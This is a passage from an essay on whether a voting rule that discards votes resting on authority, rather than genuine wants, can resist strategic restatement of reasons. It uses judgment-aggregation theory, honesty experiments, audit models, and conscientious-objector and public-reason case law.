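Methods that avoid the theorem don't remove this incentive either. One such method draws a single ballot at random and lets it decide. Nobody then has a reason to misreport his favourite, since his ballot matters only if it is drawn. But if the town first removes every ballot with an unacceptable reason, Otto can raise his chance of deciding the law from zero to 1 in 61 by restating his reason as a desire, even if the other 39 believers are candid.

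### A committee that votes on its reasons

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, study a case closer to the filter, in which groups vote on reasons as well as conclusions. In their main example, a university committee must grant a candidate tenure if and only if she is good at both teaching and research.

| Member | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Tenure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
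| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The candidate loses by two to one if the committee votes only on tenure, but she gets tenure if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results. Some advocates of deliberative democracy prefer this premise-based method because it makes a group act on reasons it has accepted together. But if the third member is determined to refuse tenure, she can vote "no" on research even though she thinks the candidate is good at it. The candidate then fails on that premise and doesn't get tenure.

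Whether the third member has an incentive to do this depends on what she cares about. Dietrich and List call people "reason-oriented" if they care only that the group's judgements on the premises match their own, and "outcome-oriented" if they care only about the conclusion. Under premise-based voting, only outcome-oriented people have an incentive to lie. If everyone is outcome-oriented, supporters can say "yes" to both premises and opponents "no" to both, whatever they believe. Dietrich and List prove that voting on the premises then leads to the same decision as voting directly on the conclusion, here tenure. The same thing happens in the town when all 40 believers restate and closure wins by 55 to 45.

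They also prove a counterpart to Gibbard's theorem for a large class of logically connected questions, including the tenure case. A rule for these questions makes one person a dictator if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, always gives complete and consistent answers, can accept or reject each proposition that logic leaves open, and cannot be manipulated.

The filter is much easier to manipulate than the committee, because only Otto reports on his motive and he only has to change one sentence. On the committee, three people vote on whether the candidate is good at research, and each of them can read her papers. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that deciding whether someone can gain by manipulating a premise-based vote is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. That may give some protection to a committee with dozens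 of interlocking questions, although a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy most of the time.

Some believers are reason-oriented in roughly Dietrich and List's sense. The man who says that he would like a cheeseburger but must not have one cares about giving the right reason, perhaps more than he cares about any law. He will therefore report his reason honestly, and the filter will reject his report.

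### People who would rather not lie

Many believers would feel uncomfortable about giving a false reason, even for a good cause. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 experiments involving more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The evidence suggests that they mainly wanted to be honest and to look honest.

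Even a mild distaste for lying could have a large effect on voters, because a single vote rarely decides anything. Suppose closure is worth 1,000 to Otto and he sees a 1 in 500 chance that his vote will decide the matter. Restating is then worth only 2 to him, so he will stay candid if avoiding a lie is worth 3. An elder whose advice moves 31 votes has a stronger incentive, since he may decide the law by himself. He can also do so without telling anyone to lie, by asking the congregation whether they love the holy day and suggesting that they mention it.

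The dice experiments may also exaggerate how honest people would be about their motives. The result of a roll is unambiguous, but a man who has kept the holy day for forty years can easily persuade himself that he loves it, and nobody will think he is lying when he says so.

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models someone who has private information, wants a listener to think it more favourable than it is, and can lie but has some reason not to. Such a person nearly always exaggerates, and however strong the reason not to lie, some people with different information make the same extreme claims. Interviewers who expected exaggeration would take a plain "I want it" less seriously. Believers would learn to say that they want the holy day with all their heart, and a cellist who said only that she was fond of Bach might sound insincere.

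Kartik and colleagues describe a procedure in which a very small preference for honesty is enough to produce truthful reports, provided that two people know the truth. In the town, Otto might report his reason while his sister separately reports what she believes it is. Only Otto's report determines whether his vote counts. His sister's report doesn't affect the result of the vote or anything she receives, but if it differs from his, Otto pays a large fine. Since she gains nothing by lying, even a slight preference for honesty leads her to tell the truth. Otto can predict this, so he tells the truth too.

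The procedure requires a second person who knows the truth and doesn't care whether the first one pays the fine. If the question is whether a roof is finished, another builder who worked on the house might meet both requirements. Otto's sister may have a good idea why he wants the shops closed, but she probably cares whether he is fined, and a stranger who doesn't care wouldn't know his reasons.

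*Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions* (Matsushima 2021) assumes even less honesty. Three or more people who all know the truth are asked to report it, and each receives small payments that depend partly on how closely the reports match. If everyone is selfish and this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end), they can all settle on the same lie. Matsushima shows that this agreement breaks down if selfishness is never common knowledge, even when all of them are selfish and know it of one another. At some level, their beliefs about one another's beliefs include the possibility of a person who slightly prefers honesty, and the payments make everyone else want to match that person's honesty.

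This result could help against a congregation that has agreed on a story, but only if the members know one another's motives. *Honesty and Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions with Asymmetric Information* (2022) extends the approach to people with private information, but only for rules that are already incentive-compatible. A rule that counts Ida's vote and discards Otto's is not incentive-compatible.

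### Evidence and audits

Ida might be able to prove her motive if she has evidence that Otto could not have. Kartik and colleagues report a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath and Barton Lipman that applies when, for any two situations, somebody has hard evidence that distinguishes them. A planner who can threaten large enough fines can then get the intended outcome in every situation without relying on anyone's honesty.

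Hard evidence of a motive is difficult to find, because Ida and Otto have done the same things every week. If Otto has closed his shop for twenty years at a loss, his record is good evidence that he is sincere, which is enough for a court testing sincerity, but it isn't good evidence that he would close without the command. A grocer who left the church and still closes on the holy day has much better evidence, but current members can't produce it without leaving. Matsushima notes that procedures can also work if the truth comes out later, as with a forecast of tomorrow's weather. Otto's motive might come out if the command changed, but that may not happen in his lifetime.

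The town could instead audit some voters and punish the liars. Let *b* be what a liar gains if his vote counts, *k* the penalty if an audit exposes him, and *q* the probability of an audit. Suppose for now that audits never make mistakes and that a liar who is caught loses the gain as well as paying the penalty. His expected gain from lying is

(1 − *q*)*b* − *qk*.

Telling the truth gives him 0, so lying does not pay if *qk* ≥ (1 − *q*)*b*, which rearranges to

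*q* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *k*).

If the gain is 20 and the penalty 180, the town has to audit one voter in ten. With a penalty of 1,980, it would need to audit only one in a hundred. Tax authorities rely on roughly this reasoning, and they can compare what people declare with what their banks report.

An auditor of motives has no equivalent of a bank record to check Otto's statement against. She can interview him again, talk to his friends and look at his past behaviour, but she will miss some liars and accuse some honest people. Let *d* be the probability that an audit exposes a liar, and *f* the probability that it wrongly fails someone like Ida. To deter Otto, the town needs *qd* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *k*). If audits catch only half the liars, the town has to audit one voter in five instead of one in ten.

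Ida gains *b* from an honest report unless an audit wrongly fails her, so she can expect *b* − *qf*(*b* + *k*). If the town audits just often enough to deter Otto, this comes to

*b*(1 − *f*/*d*).

Suppose audits catch half the liars and wrongly fail 30 per cent of honest converts. Ida's expected gain falls from 20 to 8. If audits fail both groups equally often, it falls to zero, and she has no more reason than Otto to say what she wants. A heavier penalty doesn't help her on average, because the formula no longer contains *k*. The heavier penalty lets the town hold fewer audits, but honest people who fail them suffer more. The scheme therefore depends on how well the auditor can tell Ida from Otto, which was the original difficulty.

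### Honest people with the wrong reasons

So far Ida and Otto have known why they want the shops closed, but people are often wrong about their reasons for wanting something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that position could have made a difference.

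In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered simple questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. But the students almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

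Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by asking what a plausible cause would be, much as an outside observer would. These explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be mistaken, but say they were poor at predicting them, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect.

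If they are right, the filter will sometimes reject wants it should accept. In a devout town, "scripture commands it" is the obvious reason to give for keeping the holy day. A woman who mainly loves having her family at home might sincerely give that reason because everyone around her does. The filter would reject her vote but accept one from a neighbour with the same motive whose family talks more about feelings.

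*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual lesson of the stockings study. It argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and have mistaken reasoning and memory for introspection. The shoppers might have known what deciding was like without knowing what had influenced them. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it does little to help the filter, which has to find out what a want depends on. Even if Otto knows what it is like to want the shops closed, he can't tell from that whether he would still want it without the command.

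People can also defend opinions that they never held. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others rated statements about current controversies. Each participant then read some of the answers aloud and explained them. The researchers had used a hidden strip of paper to reverse two of the statements while leaving the ratings unchanged. Somebody who had strongly agreed that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden as a way to fight crime and terrorism now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

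Participants noticed only about 47 per cent of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Many then defended the reversed opinion, and 53 per cent gave at least one argument that three independent raters all judged to support the opposite of the original answer. Participants noticed more reversals when they felt strongly about the issue, but they still missed 31 per cent when they had chosen 1 or 9, the most extreme ratings. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else, although politically active people were better at noticing reversals on current controversies.

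Some participants may have noticed but kept quiet out of embarrassment. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by promising not to judge anyone's views and by asking several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. Their findings also fit an earlier experiment on choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes how people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then explained the choice while holding the photograph they had rejected. They failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time.

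A believer who keeps the holy day every week would surely notice if someone told him that he wanted the shops open. He might not notice if an interviewer stated his preference correctly but gave a different reason for it, such as "So you want this because you love the day?" Hall and colleagues didn't test that, but their results make it doubtful that a fluent answer to her next question would be evidence of his reason before she spoke. The results also make audits harder to justify. An auditor who shows that Otto's stated reason was false has not shown that he lied, and a penalty for every false reason would punish people for being mistaken about their own reasons.

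### A machine that reads motives

An AI that could inspect people's motives, as Yudkowsky imagines one inspecting Fred's, would not need their reports. The proof about Ida and Otto would no longer apply, because it concerns what people can gain by giving false reports. If Otto said that he loved the holy day, the AI would see that he was obeying an order. It would also see that the woman who talked about scripture was motivated by her love of family meals, and it would count her vote.

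It would also have to count Ida's vote, even if her love of the day began with a command, because she now wants it for its own sake. People would therefore have no reason to lie about their wants, but they would have a reason to change them. Pascal advised unbelievers who wished they had faith to take holy water and have masses said until they came to believe. Otto could try something similar with the holy day and, if it worked, get around the filter without lying.

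Children are easier to change. Suppose the AI has discarded the votes of all 40 believers who rely on authority, so closure has lost by 45 to 15. Each of the 100 voters has one child, who grows up to take the same side, and the children of the other 60 inherit reasons that pass the test. If the 40 believers raise at least 31 of their children to want the holy day for its own sake, closure will win by at least 46 to 45 when the next generation votes. Thirty-one is also the number of believers who would have had to restate their reasons for closure to win the original vote. Raising the children to want obedience for its own sake would work just as well while the command stayed the same, and it would also give the elders 31 votes for whatever they commanded next.

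This is worse than lying in one respect. A man who gives a false reason on polling day still knows he is following an order and may one day ask whether it was a good one, but his daughter, who has learned to want obedience for its own sake, may never see a reason to ask. A filter meant to keep dogma out would have rewarded the community for teaching it more thoroughly.

The strength of the incentive would depend partly on timing. If an AI read everyone's motives once, without warning, nobody could prepare. But a designer who wanted public consent would have to explain the rule in advance, and a system that kept consulting people would give each generation time to adapt. Parents seldom plan a child's upbringing around a vote, and devout parents already hope that their children will love what they are taught. The incentive would probably matter more to leaders who plan decades ahead. Even without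 planning, communities that happened to teach love of the law would gain influence relative to those that taught only obedience.

Even excluding wants that came from indoctrination would not remove the incentive. If the designers published a list of forbidden methods, such as punishing children for doubt, a determined community could look for other methods that worked equally well. Some of the changes might be improvements, since a sect that stopped punishing doubt would be a better place to grow up.

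## Institutions that accept some reasons and refuse others

Governments have long judged people's reasons without a machine that reads motives, and people have had time to adapt to the rules. One well-documented rule worked in the opposite way to the justification filter. From 1948, American law excused a man from combat if he opposed all war because of his "religious training and belief", defined as belief in a relation to a Supreme Being that involved duties above any human ones. The law excluded political, sociological and philosophical views, as well as "a merely personal moral code". Simply hating killing therefore didn't qualify a man for the exemption, though refusing to kill because God had forbidden it could.

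The earlier draft laws of 1864 and 1917 had been easier to apply because they exempted members of churches that forbade fighting, and a clerk could check membership. In 1940 Congress dropped the membership requirement, so local draft boards had to judge what each man believed and why.

### Goodness and virtue for their own sakes

Daniel Seeger claimed the exemption in 1957. According to *United States v. Seeger* (1965), he declined to say whether he believed in a Supreme Being, and professed "belief in and devotion to goodness and virtue for their own sakes". That answer would have passed the justification filter. The authorities agreed that he was sincere, but turned him down because his objection didn't rest on a Supreme Being. A court convicted him for refusing to join the army.

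An appeals court reversed Seeger's conviction, objecting that the law distinguished between beliefs that come from within and beliefs compelled from outside. The court thought nobody could say with assurance that Seeger wasn't obeying an external command in much the same sense as a man who defers to God. The Supreme Court agreed that this line would be impossible to draw in practice, and held that Congress had not meant to draw it. The justification filter needs nearly the same line, but it favours people whose beliefs come from within.

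The Court asked instead what part a belief plays in someone's life. A sincere and meaningful belief qualified if it occupied "a place parallel to that filled by the God" of a person who clearly deserved the exemption. The Court now excluded a personal moral code only if it was a man's sole basis for objecting and had no relation to a Supreme Being. Boards could ask whether he truly held his belief, which the Court called the threshold question in every case, but they could not ask whether the belief was true or reject it as incomprehensible.

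The Court decided two other men's cases at the same time. Forest Peter had said that you could call his belief a belief in God, but "These just do not happen to be the words I use". The Court accepted his belief even though he didn't describe it in those words. In Jakobson's case, a hearing officer had decided both that he was insincere and that he had only a personal code. The appeal board turned him down without saying which finding it relied on.

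### The man who crossed out "religious"

Elliott Welsh weakened his own claim by striking the words "my religious training and" from the printed form and saying he had formed his views by reading history and sociology. An appeals court accepted this account and upheld his conviction, which carried a three-year prison sentence.

In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court reversed Welsh's conviction. Four justices held that purely moral beliefs count as religious under the statute if a man holds them as strongly as other people hold traditional religious convictions. They gave great weight to a man's statement that his views were religious, but called a statement that they were not "a highly unreliable guide", because few people knew how broadly the law used the word. What a man said about his own reasons could therefore help his claim but hardly hurt it. The statute still clearly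 excluded beliefs that were not deeply held and objections that rested solely on policy, pragmatism or expediency.

Justice Harlan supplied the fifth vote but rejected this reading, writing that Congress had plainly meant belief in God and that his colleagues had performed "a lobotomy" on the statute. He voted for Welsh because he thought the Constitution forbids Congress to excuse religious objectors but not secular objectors with equally strong convictions. I think Harlan was right about the words of the law. But his constitutional argument also extends the exemption to secular objectors, so the category would have widened even if everyone had read the statute his way.

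### Advice on filling in the form

Springer's *The Conscientious Objector at Harvard*, a student newspaper report from January 1967, describes how applicants handled the rules between the two decisions. Applicants still had to tick "yes" or "no" to say whether they believed in a Supreme Being, and most local boards, unaware of the Seeger ruling, refused anyone who did not tick "yes". Draft counsellors therefore advised students to tick "yes" if their consciences allowed, and to explain their beliefs under the next question, even if the two answers conflicted. One student ticked "yes" and then described a force that he preferred not to call God.

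Applicants also had to oppose "war in any form", which excluded anyone who objected only to Vietnam. Several students privately took the phrase to mean any form that war could take while they were young enough for the draft. They reasoned that nuclear weapons had made another Second World War impossible, so only guerrilla wars remained, and that those were always unjust. Testing the content of a view instead of the reasons for it doesn't stop restatement if people can choose what the words mean.

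Boards looked for contradictions, often by asking what an applicant would do if someone were raping his grandmother. Almost everyone said he would use force, and then had to explain why war was different. A Quaker organisation held mock hearings for practice, and a 1966 guide from Students for a Democratic Society, now in the University of Virginia Library's *The Vietnam War* exhibition, explained how to obtain conscientious objector status. Springer found that most counsellors avoided suggesting ideas to applicants, since a board would probably notice any that did not fit with the rest of the claim. They also advised filing early, because a claim made just before call-up looked suspicious.

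Claims rose sharply. According to *Draft Resistance in the Vietnam Era*, exemptions per 100 men drafted rose from 0.15 in the Second World War to 25 in 1970 and over 130 in 1972. Raley (2020), in *How Conscientious Objectors Killed the Draft*, reports that appeals against draft classifications rose from 4 per 1,000 in 1965 to 102 per 1,000 in 1969. He also cites a leader of an objectors' organisation who put applications in the first month after *Welsh* at 100,000. Raley blames the two rulings for the collapse of the draft, and quotes a congressman who predicted in 1789 that once religion declined, people would "have recourse to these pretexts" to avoid bearing arms.

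I think the figures are strong evidence that people respond to what an institution accepts, but very weak evidence of how many of the new applicants were insincere. Some had always had convictions like Seeger's and now had a reason to apply. Others came to hate war because of Vietnam, and others lied. The war was also unpopular, and the army was drafting far fewer men by 1972, which by itself raises the ratio.

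Raley quotes Curtis Tarr, who ran the draft in its last years, as doubting that even draft boards made up of professional people could determine who really passed the courts' tests. In a directive on objectors already in the forces, the Department of Defense conceded that inflexible objective standards cannot routinely establish sincerity. Studies that Raley cites found that, in practice, boards were most likely to believe members of pacifist churches, so they were again relying on evidence a clerk could check.

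### Rawls's proviso

Political philosophers have debated a wider rule about the reasons citizens should give one another for laws. John Rawls thought that free people who reason in good faith will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live. When they settle constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, they should therefore rely on public reasons, meaning reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept. Scripture is not a public reason, but "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997) allows people to bring in their religious or secular doctrines at any time, provided that in due course they also give public reasons sufficient to support what they propose. This condition, known as the proviso, is a moral duty that the law does not enforce.

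Suppose the proviso applies to the closing law, since religious freedom is at stake. The believer may tell a town meeting that God commands the day of rest, as long as he or his allies also argue that shop workers need a day at home with their families. It is less clear whether he has to mean the argument about shop workers, and three standards are possible.

- A good enough public argument is available, whatever he thinks of it. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, separates a version in which somebody must state the argument publicly from one in which it need only exist.
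- He must himself believe that the public argument is sufficient. Micah Schwartzman defends a requirement of this kind in "The Sincerity of Public Reason" (2011).
- The public argument must also be enough to move him. Robert Audi has proposed this for secular reasons.

Otto wants the shops closed only because scripture says so. If he recited the argument about families while thinking it weak, he would meet only the first standard. If he came to think the argument was good but would never have voted for the law because of it, he would meet the second as well. His neighbour, who wants the law for the workers' sake, meets all three.

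The case for the first standard is that a law needs a good justification, and an argument does not get worse because a hypocrite makes it. The case for sincerity is that public debate is supposed to improve decisions by exposing people's reasoning to criticism. If Otto doesn't believe his argument, his opponents can refute it and he will just produce another. This seems to me a good reason for Otto to be sincere, but a poor basis for deciding which votes to count, because we cannot rely on people to reveal reasons that will be used against them.

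Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, complained in the 1990s that rules like Rawls's burden citizens unequally. Many religious people believe that they must base their decisions about justice on their faith. They would have to disobey their religion to follow a rule that requires other grounds, whereas most secular citizens can follow it without violating any duty they believe they have. Rawls's defenders answer that the rule also excludes secular doctrines, such as the view that only pleasure matters. The wording is therefore even-handed, but people who hold that view seldom believe it is wrong to argue on other grounds.

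The proviso eases the burden by letting the believer give his religious reasons too, but he still needs a second set, while his secular neighbour often needs only one. Tahzib reports a related worry that public reason may over time create a secular culture in which religious citizens must "become, in and for politics, people we cannot recognize as ourselves", a phrase he takes from Ronald Dworkin. The man who would like a cheeseburger but says his Father has forbidden it could make the same complaint about having to call his restraint a desire.

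### A neutral argument for almost any law

If the rule requires only that an acceptable argument be available, it may exclude nothing. George Sher made this point in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), which argues against the view that governments should stay neutral between ideas of the good life. *Neutrality as a Constraint on Political Reasoning* (Grill 2012) sets out three versions of the requirement that Sher considered.

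1. Some possible argument for the law uses only neutral premises about value. Sher thought this too weak, because every policy has such an argument if it may be a bad one.
2. The argument must also contain no falsehoods or mistakes, and must give a stronger reason for the law than any argument gives for an alternative. This is too strong, because only the best possible law would pass.
3. The argument must contain no implausible premises or obvious fallacies, and must justify the law reasonably well. Sher settled on this version, with the person who is deciding as the judge of what is implausible or reasonable.

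The US Supreme Court applied a test of this kind to a law like the believer's in *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961). Employees of a department store had challenged their convictions for selling goods such as floor wax and a stapler on a Sunday. Maryland's rules were still headed "Sabbath Breaking". The Court accepted that Sunday laws had begun as religious laws, but upheld Maryland's because they now gave people a common day of rest. That may well have been their purpose by 1961, since people can keep a custom after they stop holding the belief behind it. But a legislator who cared only about the Sabbath could have used the same argument.

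Tahzib borrows a more extreme example from Matthew Kramer, in which a state makes Buddhism its official religion because this will keep the peace and make citizens more public-spirited. If it does have these effects, the justification is neutral and even sound, yet the country has an official religion. Tahzib concludes that neutrality must also depend on a law's effects and on the intention behind it.

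Grill objects that Sher's third version lets a law pass because of an official's honest mistake. He imagines a powerful group that installs a government to promote piety, choosing officials who wrongly believe that they are serving only neutral values. This process is hardly neutral. Parents who raise children to want the right law for its own sake influence a vote in a similar way. Sher pointed out that testing motives directly also has a problem, because a legislature could repeal a religious law and pass it again with different reasons in mind.

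Grill's remedy is to filter the reasons themselves instead of classifying laws and people. A council would leave scripture out of its deliberations and weigh the workers' need for rest against the shoppers' convenience, without having to ask Otto anything. This is an attractive way to evaluate a closing law, but the council would no longer be counting how many people want one. It would also have to decide which reasons to leave out, and Grill does not try to settle that.

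### The Secretary who went looking for a reason

Courts sometimes find that an official reason is false. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Opponents sued, partly because the Census Bureau expected the question to cut responses from households with noncitizens by about 5 per cent.

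In *Department of Commerce et al. v. New York et al* (2019), the Supreme Court found the Commerce Secretary's decision to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census "reasonable and reasonably explained", holding that he had weighed the evidence and could lawfully choose as he did. By five votes to four, the Court then sent the decision back because his explanation seemed contrived. That explanation would have satisfied anyone who asked only whether a respectable argument was available.

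The evidence against it came from the government's own papers. In a memo added to the record during the lawsuit, Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question for some time and that his department had asked whether Justice would request it. This led to the release of more than 12,000 pages of internal material, which showed that he began work on the question within a week of taking office and gave no sign that voting rights were on his mind. His staff had sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Department of Justice before they tried the Justice Department's civil rights division. The Department of Justice seemed more interested in helping Ross than in getting the data.

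The Court said that judges may not reject an official's stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones, and that politics routinely influences such decisions. In this case, however, the only stated reason appeared to have played no real part. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", in a passage quoted by Courthouse News.

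The ruling left the administration free to try again to add the question, as SCOTUSblog noted, although the administration had told the justices that it needed to finalise the form within days. *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) recounts that officials said the census would go ahead without the question, and that the President contradicted them before giving way. With a few more months and more careful e-mails, the government might have offered a reason that nobody could disprove.

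Ross's department left evidence because it wrote to other people for help finding a reason before it knew that a court would read the letters. A believer can change "scripture commands it" to "I want it" in his head, so the nearest equivalent evidence is what he said before he learned the rule and whether his story changed when the rule did. Welsh's case shows how easily such evidence misleads. He first called his beliefs nonreligious, then wrote to his appeal board that they were religious "in the ethical sense of the word". He explained that he had first used "religious" in its ordinary sense, and nobody doubted his convictions, though the change looks like a restatement made to fit the law.

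### When officials stop asking

An institution that cannot judge people's reasons might instead make their choice more burdensome. In 1977 West Germany tried letting conscripts refuse military service just by submitting a written declaration, but its Constitutional Court struck the law down the next year. From 1984 the state replaced most oral hearings with written applications and made civilian service a third longer than military service. The extra months tested how badly a man wanted to stay out of the army but not why, since a pacifist who hated killing and one who obeyed his church would both have served them.

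If institutions stop asking for reasons, other people lose the chance to check those reasons. Ross's opponents could expose his only because the law obliged him to state one. Answering can also change the person who answers. One Harvard objector told Springer that he had resented having to prove his objection but was now glad of it, because the form "makes you think, makes you evaluate yourself". But Springer also counted about 40 men who were in prison because the authorities had rejected their claims. Officials could keep most of the benefit by asking for reasons and publishing them without letting the answers decide who goes to prison or whose vote counts.

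These institutions differ from a procedure that idealises preferences. Seeger asked only not to fight, whereas the believer wants to close other people's shops, so generosity to Seeger is no precedent for treating an external preference the same way. Rawls's proviso and the census ruling concern the justifications people owe one another. An argument that Otto's neighbours could accept may justify a law to them, but it is no evidence of what Otto would want if he knew more and reasoned better.

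An idealising AI might also inspect minds, which no draft board could do. But as with the sincere convert, this would not have settled the cases of Seeger and Welsh, because the authorities already accepted that both men were sincere. They disagreed about whether that kind of conviction should count, and Welsh had told them what kind his was when he crossed out the words on the form.
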